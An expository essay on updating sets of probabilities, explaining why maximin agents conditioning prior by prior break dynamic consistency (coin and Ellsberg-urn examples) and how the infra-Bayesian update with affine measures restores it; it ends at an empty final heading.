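# Updating sets of probabilities consistently: why an agent must specify what it would do off the observed history

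## What does it mean to update consistently, and why is it easy with a single probability?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The agent updates when it learns something new and revises its opinion about what is likely, and therefore its ranking of the available options. The textbook method is Bayesian conditioning, in which the agent drops every possibility that the new information excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. An agent that conditions can forget everything that might have happened but did not, and still do what it would have planned to do beforehand. An agent whose uncertainty does not fit into a single probability distribution generally cannot.

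### Policies and histories

Most choices come in a sequence in which an agent acts, observes something, and acts again. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given moment. A decision tree lays out all possible histories as paths from a common root, with a branch for each action the agent might take and each observation it might make. A *policy* assigns an action to every history the agent might observe. Once the agent has observed a particular history, the branches which that history rules out are *off-history*. The off-history policy is the part of the policy that assigns actions everywhere except after the observed history.

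The standard approach treats a whole plan as one choice. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defended this with the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and has a sixth that may be rotten. If the sixth egg spoils the omelette, the cook must then decide what else to eat. Savage enlarged the list of options to include that later decision, so that "break it into the bowl" becomes "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and so on for the other possibilities. An option is then a rule that attaches a consequence to each state of the world, and a chain of decisions becomes one decision made at the start.

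Savage conceded that the advice is "utterly ridiculous" if taken to the extreme. Nobody can plan a picnic or play a game of chess by first surveying every possible policy. A real agent would much rather make each decision when it comes up, considering only the branches that remain. Whether it can do this and still follow the plan it would have made at the root depends on how it represents its uncertainty.

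### Why hold a set of probabilities?

The orthodox view represents an agent's uncertainty by one probability distribution, which requires a lot of precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the chance that global mean temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would struggle to say why the answer isn't 0.75001. Evidence can also be definite without being specific, as when someone knows only that a coin's bias towards heads lies somewhere between 2/3 and 1. An alternative is to represent the agent's uncertainty by a *set of probabilities*, or credal set, which contains every distribution the agent regards as possible. Authors usually assume that the set is closed and convex, so that it includes its limit points and every mixture of its members.

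The theory of learning agents gives a different reason to use sets of probabilities. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, points out that the world contains the agent itself and may contain things more complex than the agent, so no hypothesis the agent can compute will describe the world exactly. The agent may still be able to learn that the world has some simple property, such as that every second digit in a stream of data is a zero. The natural way to write down this partial hypothesis is as the set of all distributions that have the property, with no opinion about which of them is right. More observations would not solve the problem, because the agent's hypotheses would all still be too simple.

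The best-known evidence that people sometimes reason this way is a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg (1961). An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution can support both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. A set of distributions can support both if every member gives red a probability of 1/3 while the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Not everyone has these preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and some economists attribute them to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. The example still shows that the preferences are coherent on some account of uncertainty.

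A set of distributions does not yet tell the agent what to do, because each option now has a range of expected utilities. The rule that matters most here is *maximin expected utility*: rank each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. In symbols, with C for the set and E_p for expectation under the distribution p,

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[f].

For the urn, with a prize worth 1, the rule assigns 1/3 to the bet on red, 0 to the bet on blue, 2/3 to "blue or yellow" and 1/3 to "red or yellow". These values match the preferences Ellsberg described. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, showed exactly which preferences the rule represents. Their key step was to weaken the usual independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with any third option does not change their ranking. They required this only when the third option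 pays the same in every state.

Agents with sets of probabilities can also use decision rules other than maximin. Under Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, which Bradley discusses in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, an agent may choose any option that has the highest expected utility according to at least one distribution in the set. Under minimax regret, which Savage suggested, the agent chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best available alternative is smallest.

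### Two requirements on choice after an observation

Let A be the event that the agent makes a certain observation. We write "f on A, g off A" for the option that gives what f gives if A occurs and what g gives otherwise. A policy has this form, where f is what the agent gets by following its plan after the observation, and g is what it gets by following its off-history policy if A does not occur.

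*Dynamic consistency* is agreement between the plan an agent makes before an observation and the choice it makes afterward. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, define it as follows. Suppose that, before the observation, the agent chooses "f on A, g off A" from the options available. Then after observing A, it must rank f at least as high as any f′ for which "f′ on A, g off A" was also available. The comparison is restricted to plans that agree off A because someone who has spread a fixed budget over several bets will see, once the result is in, that putting everything on the winner would have paid more. This isn't inconsistent, since the concentrated bet would have paid less had the result been different.

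In the theory of dynamic choice, *consequentialism* is the requirement that choice after an observation depend only on what can still happen. (It is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name.) If f and f′ are the options that remain after A, the agent's ranking of them can depend on what they pay in the states where A holds, but not on g. In terms of the tree, the agent can treat the branch it is on as the entire problem.

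Both requirements are attractive. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that an agent that violates dynamic consistency can strictly prefer not to receive free information, because it foresees that it would use the information to depart from its own plan. Consequentialism lets an agent put off a decision until it has to make it, and then decide without considering what it would have done had it observed something else.

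### One probability satisfies both

Take an agent with a single distribution P that gives both A and its complement positive probability. Expected utility is a sum over states, and one can split the sum into the states where A holds and those where it does not:

E[f on A, g off A] = P(A)E[f|A] + P(not A)E[g|not A].

Now compare two plans that differ only in what they prescribe after A. The term P(not A)E[g|not A] is the same number in both, so it cancels when one subtracts:

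E[f on A, g off A] − E[f′ on A, g off A] = P(A)(E[f|A] − E[f′|A]).

Since P(A) is positive, the plan with f is better exactly when f has the higher conditional expectation. An agent that conditions on A and maximises expected utility therefore carries out its earlier plan, which is called dynamic consistency. The off-history policy g does not appear on the right-hand side, so the agent can choose without knowing anything about it, which is called consequentialism. This holds even if the off-history term is very large and the agent has no idea how large.

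Conversely, Hanany and Klibanoff show that if an expected-utility maximiser updates by adopting a new distribution after each event of positive probability, dynamic consistency requires that distribution to be the Bayesian one. Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) starts from preferences alone and formally proves how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating are related.

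Savage had reached the same cancellation without assuming any probabilities. He introduced it through a businessman who is wondering whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election relevant. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. He concludes that he should buy. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*. He thought it too loose to serve as an axiom, because it refers to what a person would know, and he put in its place a postulate, P2, about preferences between options. In the present notation:

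If "f on A, g off A" is at least as good as "f′ on A, g off A", then the same ranking holds when any other g′ replaces g in both.

Strictly speaking, the businessman's reasoning differs from the postulate P2. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) observe in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage also used the informal principle to motivate another postulate. They also prove that, for an agent with a complete and transitive ranking, P2 is equivalent to a form of case-by-case reasoning: if switching from f′ to f is no loss in any one cell of a partition, with the payoffs elsewhere held fixed, then f is at least as good as f′ overall. Nearly all decision theorists now call P2 the "sure-thing principle", and this section does the same for convenience.

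P2 matters for updating because of how Savage treats a decision made after an observation. Suppose a person will learn whether A holds and then choose between f and f′. Savage rewrites this as a choice made now among four plans: f in either case, f′ in either case, f on A and f′ off it, or f′ on A and f off it. If the person learns that A holds, they do what the best plan prescribes on A. This builds in dynamic consistency, because the earlier plan determines the later choice. P2 guarantees that the choice on A does not depend on what the plan prescribes off A, so an agent that sticks to its plans can ignore the rest of the tree.

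### Where the argument fails for a set

With a set of distributions and the maximin rule, the value of a plan is

V(f on A, g off A) = min over p in C of { p(A)E_p[f|A] + p(not A)E_p[g|not A] }.

The old decomposition still holds for each distribution separately. But the minimum of a sum is at least as large as the sum of the minima, and it is strictly larger unless a single distribution minimises both terms. A distribution that gives f a low expected payoff after A may give g a high one if A does not occur, in which case the two parts of the plan hedge each other.

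It is worth being exact about which step breaks. Maximin does let constants cancel: Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that adding a fixed amount to an option's utility in every state raises its maximin value by that same amount. The trouble is that the off-history term is no longer a constant in the required sense. It is still the same for every option under comparison, but it now differs from one distribution to another. Suppose p is a worst distribution for the plan with f, and q a worst distribution for the plan with f′. Subtracting one value from the other leaves

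p(not A)E_p[g|not A] − q(not A)E_q[g|not A],

which need not be zero when p and q differ. A change in g can alter this difference, and it can also alter which distributions are worst in the first place. So the ranking of f and f′ can turn on what the agent would have received, and would have done, had A not occurred. (The factor p(A), harmless before, now varies across the set as well.) If the off-history term happens to take the same value under every distribution in C, it cancels as it did for a single probability.

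Ellsberg's urn is an example of this. Let A be the event that the marble is red or blue. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, which is nothing in the first pair and the prize in the second. Under P2 that difference should not matter, yet the preference between red and blue reverses. A bet on blue alone does worst if the urn contains no blue marbles. If the bet also pays on yellow, the lack of blue marbles no longer hurts it, because all sixty marbles that could be blue or yellow win.

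An agent with such preferences cannot satisfy both requirements. Suppose it strictly prefers the plan with f when the off-history payoff is g, and strictly prefers the plan with f′ when that payoff is g′. Dynamic consistency requires it to stay with f after A in the first problem and with f′ in the second. Consequentialism requires it to rank f and f′ the same way in both, since the two problems are identical from A onwards. Exact indifference after A does not resolve the conflict, because a tiny bonus added to f on A would break the tie in favour of f while leaving f′ the better plan in the second problem. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) states the general result that preferences sensitive to this kind of uncertainty must violate one requirement or the other. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, writes that violations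 of the sure-thing principle give rise to dynamic inconsistency, but this follows only if consequentialism is assumed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard way to update a set is to condition each distribution separately, leaving out any that gave the observation probability zero. This discards the off-history terms. An agent that wants to act on its earlier plan has to keep those terms in some form, as infra-Bayesian updating does by attaching a second number to each measure. To calculate them, the agent must specify what it would have done off the observed history.

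## Why does conditioning every probability in the set go wrong?

Conditioning each distribution in the set separately is called *prior-by-prior updating*. Economists also call it full Bayesian updating, and statisticians call it the generalised Bayes rule. It discards the off-history terms, and Diffractor and Vanessa give an example, small enough to check by hand, in which an agent that does this can no longer tell a good choice from a bad one.

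### A coin and two environments

Someone flips a fair coin and shows it to the agent, which then says "heads" or "tails" and receives a reward. The size of the reward depends on the environment. In the theory of learning agents, an *environment* is a rule that fixes how likely each observation is and what follows from each action. The agent knows that it is in one of two environments and has no opinion about which:

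- COPY pays 1 if the agent's answer matches the coin, and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

This fits the framework of the previous section. A state specifies both the face of the coin and the environment. The set C contains one distribution for each environment, and both distributions give heads a probability of 1/2. (One could add their mixtures to make the set convex. Nothing below would change, because the expected reward under a mixture always lies between the expected rewards in COPY and in REVERSE HEADS.)

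A policy consists of an answer for tails and an answer for heads, so there are four policies that do not involve randomising:

| Answer on tails | Answer on heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

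For instance, an agent that always says "tails" matches the coin half the time, so it averages 0.5 in COPY. In REVERSE HEADS it gets 0.5 on tails and 1 on heads, averaging 0.75. Its worst-case average, 0.5, is the highest in the table, so a maximin agent plans to say "tails" whatever the coin shows.

### What happens when the coin shows heads

Suppose the coin comes up heads, and the agent updates each prior separately. Both environments gave heads the same probability, so the agent has learned nothing about which one it is in. In COPY, "heads" now pays 1 and "tails" pays 0, while in REVERSE HEADS the payoffs are swapped. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. Before the flip, it preferred to say "tails" on heads. Given that it says "tails" on tails, its plan was worth 0.5 with "tails" on heads and only 0.25 with "heads" on heads.

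To get the right answer, the agent must add back what each environment would have contributed had the coin shown tails. It would have said "tails", which earns 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Tails had a probability of 1/2, so the contributions are 0.5 and 0.25. The contribution from heads is likewise half of what the answer pays. With COPY written first in each bracket, this gives

"tails": min(0.5 + 0, 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.5

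"heads": min(0.5 + 0.5, 0.25 + 0) = 0.25.

These are the same numbers as in the table, and "tails" is the better choice. The agent has already secured more in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS, so a cautious agent should use its remaining choice to do better in REVERSE HEADS.

Now suppose that the agent would have said "heads" on tails. Diffractor and Vanessa call this a bad move, but an agent might have committed itself to it. The off-history contribution in COPY falls from 0.5 to 0, while in REVERSE HEADS it stays at 0.25. COPY is now the environment in which the agent has secured less, and the comparison becomes

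"tails": min(0 + 0, 0.25 + 0.5) = 0

"heads": min(0 + 0.5, 0.25 + 0) = 0.25.

The better answer on heads has reversed, even though the coin, the environments and the rewards available after heads are the same. The only difference is what the agent would have said on tails, so no rule that ignores this can give the right answer in both cases. The example violates Savage's P2, because changing the part that two plans share reverses their ranking.

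An indifferent agent can break the tie in favour of its plan, but a small bonus is enough to remove the tie. Suppose both environments add a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for saying "heads" when the coin shows heads. After prior-by-prior updating, "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" still has a worst case of 0, so the agent strictly prefers "heads" and abandons its plan. Judged from before the flip, saying "tails" on tails and "heads" on heads is worth only 0.3 even with the bonus, while always saying "tails" is worth 0.5.

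If the coin had shown tails, saying "tails" would have had a worst case of 0.5 and saying "heads" a worst case of 0. The agent would therefore have said "tails", as it does under the best policy. So an agent that updates prior by prior may follow its plan on some branches and depart from it on others.

### Randomising does not help

Maximin agents often gain by randomising, because mixing two actions can hedge between a distribution under which one does badly and a distribution under which the other does. The tie on heads may only show that the agent should toss a second coin to choose its action. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies, so the calculation in this subsection is not theirs, but it follows directly from their payoffs.

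Let x be the probability with which the agent says "heads" when the coin shows heads. If it says "tails" on tails, its expected reward is

0.5 + 0.5x in COPY, and 0.25 + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.75 − 0.5x in REVERSE HEADS.

The reward in COPY rises with x and the reward in REVERSE HEADS falls, so the lower of the two is greatest where they are equal, at x = 1/4, where both are 0.625. If the agent says "heads" on tails instead, its expected reward is 0.5x in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5x in REVERSE HEADS. These are equal at x = 3/4, where both are 0.375. Randomising makes the agent better off in each case, but the right probability still depends on what it would have said on tails.

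An agent that has updated prior by prior compares x, its expected reward after heads in COPY, with 1 − x, its expected reward after heads in REVERSE HEADS. It chooses x = 1/2 whatever its off-history policy. By the earlier plan's standard, this choice is worth 0.5 rather than 0.625 if the agent says "tails" on tails, and 0.25 rather than 0.375 if it says "heads". The agent loses 0.125 either way, but x is too high in one case and too low in the other.

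Choosing x = 1/2 is correct for only one off-history policy. If the agent says "tails" on tails with probability y, the best x is 0.75 − 0.5y, which equals 1/2 only when y = 1/2. The off-history contribution is then 0.25 in both environments, so it cancels as it would for a single probability.

All this assumes that the agent's random device is independent of the environment. Diffractor and Vanessa do not want to assume that, because a generator might be biased, or something in the environment might be able to read it. They therefore treat the generator as part of the environment and let the agent choose only whether to consult it. If the worst environment can depend on the result of the agent's randomisation, the agent does no better by randomising than it does in the table above. An agent that says "tails" on tails then does best by also saying "tails" on heads, and prior-by-prior updating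 again gives a tie.

### Ellsberg's urn with an announcement

Economists usually make the point with Ellsberg's urn, where many people report the preferences that cause the trouble, so the example may look less contrived than the payoffs in the coin example. As before, red has a probability of 1/3 and the other sixty marbles are blue or yellow. Let b be the probability of blue, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Yellow then has a probability of 2/3 − b.

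In the dynamic version, someone draws a marble and announces whether it is yellow. If it is not, the agent bets on red or on blue for a prize worth 1. If it is yellow, there is nothing left to choose, and the agent gets either nothing or the prize, depending on which version of the problem it faces. Call the versions "yellow loses" and "yellow wins". As Hanany and Klibanoff note, the announcement makes no essential difference to the plans available, because the agent's choice only matters if the marble is not yellow. The plans are the four bets from the original puzzle, and their worst-case values are as before:

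| Bet after "not yellow" | Value of the plan if yellow loses | Value of the plan if yellow wins | Value after prior-by-prior updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The last column comes from conditioning each distribution on "not yellow". The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3, when none of the sixty marbles is yellow, to 1, when all of them are. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain’t bad* gives the same range for an urn with the same proportions. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent therefore bets on red in both versions. It had planned to do this if yellow loses, but if yellow wins it had planned to bet on blue, so betting on red replaces a plan worth 2/3 with one worth 1/3.

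The distribution that makes blue look worst, with b = 0, also makes yellow most likely, so the plan to bet on blue is safe if yellow also wins. Once the agent conditions on "not yellow", though, the yellow marbles drop out of the calculation, and the same bet looks like the riskiest available. To choose between red and blue as it planned, the agent needs to know what it would have received if the marble had been yellow.

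The problem can arise without total ignorance about the blue marbles. Hanany and Klibanoff use a narrower set. Translated into the present colours, it gives red a probability of 1/3 and blue a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. If yellow loses, the plan to bet on red is worth 1/3 and the plan to bet on blue is worth 1/4. If yellow wins, they are worth 7/12 and 2/3. After prior-by-prior updating, the worst-case probability is 4/9 for red and 3/7 for blue, so the agent again bets on red in both versions.

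Conditioning the set in another way would not solve the problem. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, and conditions those. In the original urn, "not yellow" is most probable when b = 2/3. The agent then believes that blue has a probability of 2/3 and bets on blue in both versions, which is right only if yellow wins. (In the coin example, maximum likelihood updating keeps both environments, because each gave heads a probability of 1/2, so the tie remains.) Any rule that uses only the set and the announcement recommends the same bet in both versions of the urn problem, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

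Letting the agent randomise makes matters worse. An agent that has conditioned prior by prior can toss a fair coin to choose between red and blue, which guarantees an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. It prefers this to either pure bet. But judged as a plan made in advance, the coin toss guarantees only a 1/6 chance of winning if yellow loses, compared with 1/3 for betting on red. If yellow wins, it guarantees 1/2, compared with 2/3 for betting on blue. The agent therefore departs from its plan in both versions of the problem, whereas without randomising it did so in only one.

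### Why no update rule can avoid the conflict

The failure extends beyond maximin and these examples. In *Consistent Dynamic Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, Lapied and Toquebeuf (2007) prove that any agent with a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism also satisfies the sure-thing principle. Their form of dynamic consistency is stronger than Hanany and Klibanoff's because it requires the agent to rank any two plans that differ only on A the same way before and after observing A, even if it would have chosen neither. In both the coin and urn examples, the sure-thing principle fails for some event, so an agent with those preferences has to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

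Ghirardato extends this to a complete characterisation of the Bayesian agent. In Lapied and Toquebeuf's statement of the theorem, the agent ranks options conditional on every event. If these rankings satisfy dynamic consistency, consequentialism and all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, then the agent maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. The converse also holds. So an agent that satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism however its information arrives, along with Savage's other axioms, cannot have a set of probabilities that affects its choices.

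Authors have tried to avoid this theorem's conclusion by dropping two of its assumptions. The first is that the requirements hold for every event. An agent usually knows roughly what it might observe, and Lapied and Toquebeuf point out that if the information structure is fixed in advance, the argument establishes the sure-thing principle only for the events in that structure. This is much weaker than Savage's axiom P2, but it helps only an agent whose preferences satisfy P2 for those events. It doesn't help the agent in the coin example, which knows that it will see only heads or tails and violates P2 for heads.

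The other assumption is *reduction*, that the agent cares only about which consequence it gets in which state, and not about the stages by which the uncertainty resolves. Hanany and Klibanoff cite Wang's *Conditional preferences and updating* (2003) as an example of a theory that keeps dynamic consistency and consequentialism by giving up reduction. Without reduction, an agent can value identical payoffs differently depending on whether someone makes an announcement it has no use for. Suppose that, in the urn example, a maximin agent values the problem in which yellow wins by working backwards, taking the worst case after "not yellow" first and then the worst case over whether the marble is yellow. After "not yellow", a bet on blue is worth 0. The worst case at the earlier stage is then that no marble is yellow, so the whole plan is worth 0. The same bet with no announcement along the way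 is worth 2/3. This agent never departs from its plan, but only because it planned to bet on red from the start.

Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, had earlier reached a related result from different assumptions. Wang summarises it as showing that if one keeps all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, and adds dynamic consistency, then updating must be Bayesian. On Hanany and Klibanoff's account, this result differs from Ghirardato's theorem in two ways, though readers often treat the two as the same. First, Epstein and Le Breton do not assume consequentialism, since they allow the updated ranking to depend on what the original plan would have paid if A had not occurred. Second, they conclude only that the agent is *probabilistically sophisticated*, meaning that it assigns a single probability to each event and judges an option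 by the probabilities of its consequences. Such an agent need not maximise expected utility, but it cannot have Ellsberg's preferences.

The conflict survives even when the agent is allowed to remember its plan, because Epstein and Le Breton also require the updated rankings to satisfy Savage's other axioms. One of those axioms says that which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Suppose yellow pays 1 in the urn problem, and the agent still takes that payoff into account after hearing "not yellow". If a correct bet pays 1 and an incorrect one pays 0, betting on blue is worth 2/3 and betting on red 1/3. If both payoffs rise by 1 while yellow still pays 1, betting on red is worth 4/3 and betting on blue only 1. The agent would therefore rather bet on blue at the lower payoffs and on red at the higher ones, which violates the axiom. A maximin agent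 that has observed nothing never does this, because it always prefers to bet on the event with the higher minimum probability.

Remembering the off-history payoff is therefore not enough to ensure that the agent sticks to its plans. The agent must also either accept updated preferences of a different kind from its original ones or settle for a weaker form of dynamic consistency, as Hanany and Klibanoff do.

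### An objection to the formal argument

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that these results rest on a mistake about what dynamic consistency requires. His example is an investor considering a company that is testing its only drug. She has solid evidence of a 1/3 chance that the drug performs regularly, but no idea how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. Her choices have the same structure as the bets on the urn, with "bad" replacing yellow. The standard argument assumes that she expects to learn exactly whether the performance is bad. But she might think the company could release the full results or say nothing at all. Her choice today would then be a plan for several contingencies. She might prefer one investment after hearing "not bad" and the other after hearing nothing, and whichever she prefers today will agree with her preference in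 one of those contingencies.

Hill is right that a plan can only cover the contingencies an agent has in mind, and this weakens the argument wherever a theorist has imposed a decision tree on someone. But this point doesn't help in the coin example, where the agent knows that it will see the coin. For such cases, Hill proves that if the agent expects only the observations in the tree, then dynamic consistency, properly formulated, restricts the set of probabilities it can hold, and the permitted sets do not produce Ellsberg's preferences. On this view, an agent that is unsure only between COPY and REVERSE HEADS would have the wrong set for the problem it faces. This position is coherent, but it removes the conflict by ruling out the beliefs that caused it, so an agent whose evidence does narrow things down to those two environments would have to pretend that it knew less.

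### Three ways out

Siniscalchi argues that a theorist can have only two of three desirable things in full, though it is possible to have a little of each: room for any attitude to uncertainty, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism. He was replying to Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who had concluded that the preferences themselves are at fault, and that someone who makes Ellsberg's choices should be embarrassed by them after seeing where they lead. Siniscalchi answers that each awkward pattern of behaviour makes sense once we know which property the agent has given up, and that the embarrassment is a matter of taste. Anyone who wants to keep sets of probabilities can respond in three kinds of ways.

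An agent can give up consequentialism by letting its update depend on facts about histories it did not observe. In the coin example, when the coin lands heads, the agent would recall that it says "tails" when the coin lands tails, work out what that would have earned in each environment, and say "tails" again. Infra-Bayesian updating and Hanany and Klibanoff's rules both work this way, and Mark Machina had earlier defended the general idea for preferences over lotteries. The agent keeps its full range of attitudes to uncertainty and carries out its plans, but to choose on one branch it must also know what it would have done on the others.

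A theorist can instead restrict the sets of probabilities, or the events the agent may learn, so that the conflict never arises. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider did this by fixing the information structure in advance and requiring the set to be *rectangular*. Roughly, this means the set contains every combination of its probabilities for the agent's next observation with its probabilities for what follows. Prior-by-prior updating is then dynamically consistent for the observations in that structure. According to Siniscalchi, this approach has been the most popular in applications. Rectangularity rules out the set in the coin example and, if the announcement is "not yellow", the set in the urn example.

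The remaining option is to keep prior-by-prior updating and accept that the agent will sometimes depart from its plan. Siniscalchi favours *consistent planning*, in which the agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses now among the plans it will actually carry out. In the coin example with the 0.1 bonus, such an agent knows that it will say "heads" if it sees heads, so its prospects are worth 0.3. It would rather commit to "tails" before the flip, or answer "tails" without looking at the coin, since either would guarantee it 0.5.

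## What must an update carry forward besides probabilities?

Infra-Bayesianism keeps sets of probabilities and dynamic consistency, and gives up consequentialism. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor), pointed out in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an agent with an ordinary set of probabilities can choose its whole policy at the start and then follow it. But it has no way to update. An agent that wants to make decisions as they come up needs to replace its original set after an observation with something that ranks its remaining options as its plan did. The infra-Bayesian update produces this replacement by leaving the measures unnormalised, adding a constant to each, and then rescaling all of them together.

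To keep the arithmetic simple, let there be finitely many states, and let utilities lie between 0 and 1.

### Unnormalised measures

Diffractor and Vanessa split every update into two steps. The agent first removes the part of each distribution that lies outside the observed event, then rescales what is left. There is only one sensible way to rescale a single distribution, but a set can be rescaled in several ways, and prior-by-prior updating uses a bad one.

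Suppose the set contains two distributions, p and q, and the agent observes an event A that has probability 0.5 under p and 0.01 under q. Prior-by-prior updating restricts each distribution to A, then multiplies p by 2 and q by 100 so that each sums to one again. This rescaling discards the fact that A was fifty times as probable under p as under q. The agent can keep that information by not rescaling. Each restricted distribution is then a *measure*, which assigns a non-negative weight to each state but need not sum to one. The total weight of a measure is its mass, which here is 0.5 for p and 0.01 for q.

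Measures alone still give wrong answers. Suppose the agent must choose between two options after observing A. Option f has a conditional expected utility of 0.8 under p and 0.2 under q, and option f′ has 0.4 under p and 0.9 under q. If A had not occurred, the agent would have received 0.6 whichever option it chose. If the agent uses only the measures, f scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under p and 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 under q, while f′ scores 0.2 and 0.009. Both options score lowest under q, so the agent chooses f′ because of a distribution that gave A almost no chance.

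### A constant for the other branches

The scores under q are low because nearly all the utility that the agent expects under q lies where A fails. To correct for this, the agent adds back the utility it expects there, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 under p and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under q. With these constants added, f scores 0.7 under p and 0.596 under q, and f′ scores 0.5 under p and 0.603 under q. The worst cases are now 0.596 for f and 0.5 for f′, the same as for the two complete plans before the observation.

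The agent needs a pair (m, b) for each distribution, where m is a measure on A and b is a nonnegative number. The pair gives an option f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of f's payoffs weighted by m. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy call the pair an *affine measure*, or a-measure, because a linear function plus a constant is affine. Kosoy says on AXRP that the constant b represents expected utility in the counterfactual scenarios, and the total mass of m represents the prior probability of ending up on the present branch.

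The original formulation also allows measures with negative parts, provided that b is large enough to cover them. These measures make some of the theorems neater. Diffractor and Vanessa compare them to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, because both appear in intermediate steps but never in the final results.

### Rescaling the whole set at once

The agent could stop here, because the pairs already rank its options correctly. Rescaling puts the values back on a standard scale, on which an option that pays 0 in every remaining state is worth 0 and an option that pays 1 in every remaining state is worth 1. To do this, the agent subtracts one number from all the constants and divides all the masses and constants by another. Every pair gets the same treatment, so the ranking of options cannot change. (Dividing each pair by its own mass would change it.)

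In the example, an option that pays 0 on A is worth the smaller constant, 0.3, so the agent subtracts 0.3 from both constants. An option that pays 1 on A is then worth 0.5 under p and 0.01 + 0.294 = 0.304 under q. The agent divides by the lower value, 0.304.

| Method | Value of f | Value of f′ |
|---|---|---|
| Condition each distribution separately | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Measures without constants | 0.002 | 0.009 |
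| Measures with constants | 0.596 | 0.5 |
| The same after rescaling | 0.97 | 0.66 |

An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set of such pairs, normalised in this way, that also contains every pair one could add without lowering the value of any option. Diffractor and Vanessa wanted "secretly equivalent" sets to count as the same hypothesis. The last condition collapses them into one set, so any two different infradistributions give different values to at least one option. Examples can leave out the pairs this condition adds, since they never affect a worst case.

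An ordinary set of probabilities fits this definition. Each member p becomes the pair (p, 0), with mass 1 and nothing yet secured elsewhere.

### The update as a formula

The worst-case value of f, written h(f), is the lowest value of m(f) + b over the pairs (m, b) in the set. Kosoy told AXRP that she finds it more elegant to work with h directly. On this view, probability distributions are "just gadgets for taking expected values", and a single distribution is linear, meaning that the value of an average of two options is the average of their values. An infradistribution replaces linearity with two weaker properties. It is monotone, so an option that is at least as good in every state is worth at least as much. It is also concave, so an average of two options is worth at least the average of their values, and usually more if they hedge each other. Subject to some technical conditions, the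 sets of pairs and the functions h describe the same objects, and one can recover either from the other.

Let A be the observed event, and let g be what the agent would have received off A. The three stages together give an option f the updated value

Besides probabilities, an update must carry forward g, the payoffs of the agent's plan if A does not occur. If h gives the value of each plan before the update, then the value of f after observing A is [h(f on A, g off A) − h(0 on A, g off A)] / [h(1 on A, g off A) − h(0 on A, g off A)].

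Call the denominator S. The matching operation on pairs is

(m, b) ↦ (1/S) × (m restricted to A, b + m(g off A) − h(0 on A, g off A)),

where m(g off A) is the sum of g's payoffs over the states outside A, weighted by m. Reading from left to right, the agent cuts the measure down to A, adds the expected utility it would have got elsewhere to the constant, subtracts the shared amount, and divides everything by S.

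Dynamic consistency follows in one line. Rearranging the formula gives

h(f on A, g off A) = h(0 on A, g off A) + S × (updated value of f).

The left-hand side is the value of the complete plan before the observation. On the right, only the last factor depends on f, so as long as S is positive, the agent ranks its options after A exactly as it ranked the plans containing them, including plans it would never have chosen. This is the stronger form of dynamic consistency that Lapied and Toquebeuf use.

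This consistency holds by definition, since the updated value is just the old value of the plan on a new scale. An agent that remembered its original set and recomputed the whole plan would make the same choices. But with this construction, the agent can discard the original set, because one number per measure captures everything it needs from the other branches. The result is again an infradistribution, now over only the states in A, which the agent can update in the same way when it next learns something.

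With a single probability distribution P, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule because g contributes the same amount to every term and cancels. The numerator becomes P(A)E[f|A] and the denominator becomes P(A), so the updated value is E[f|A] for any choice of g.

### The coin after heads

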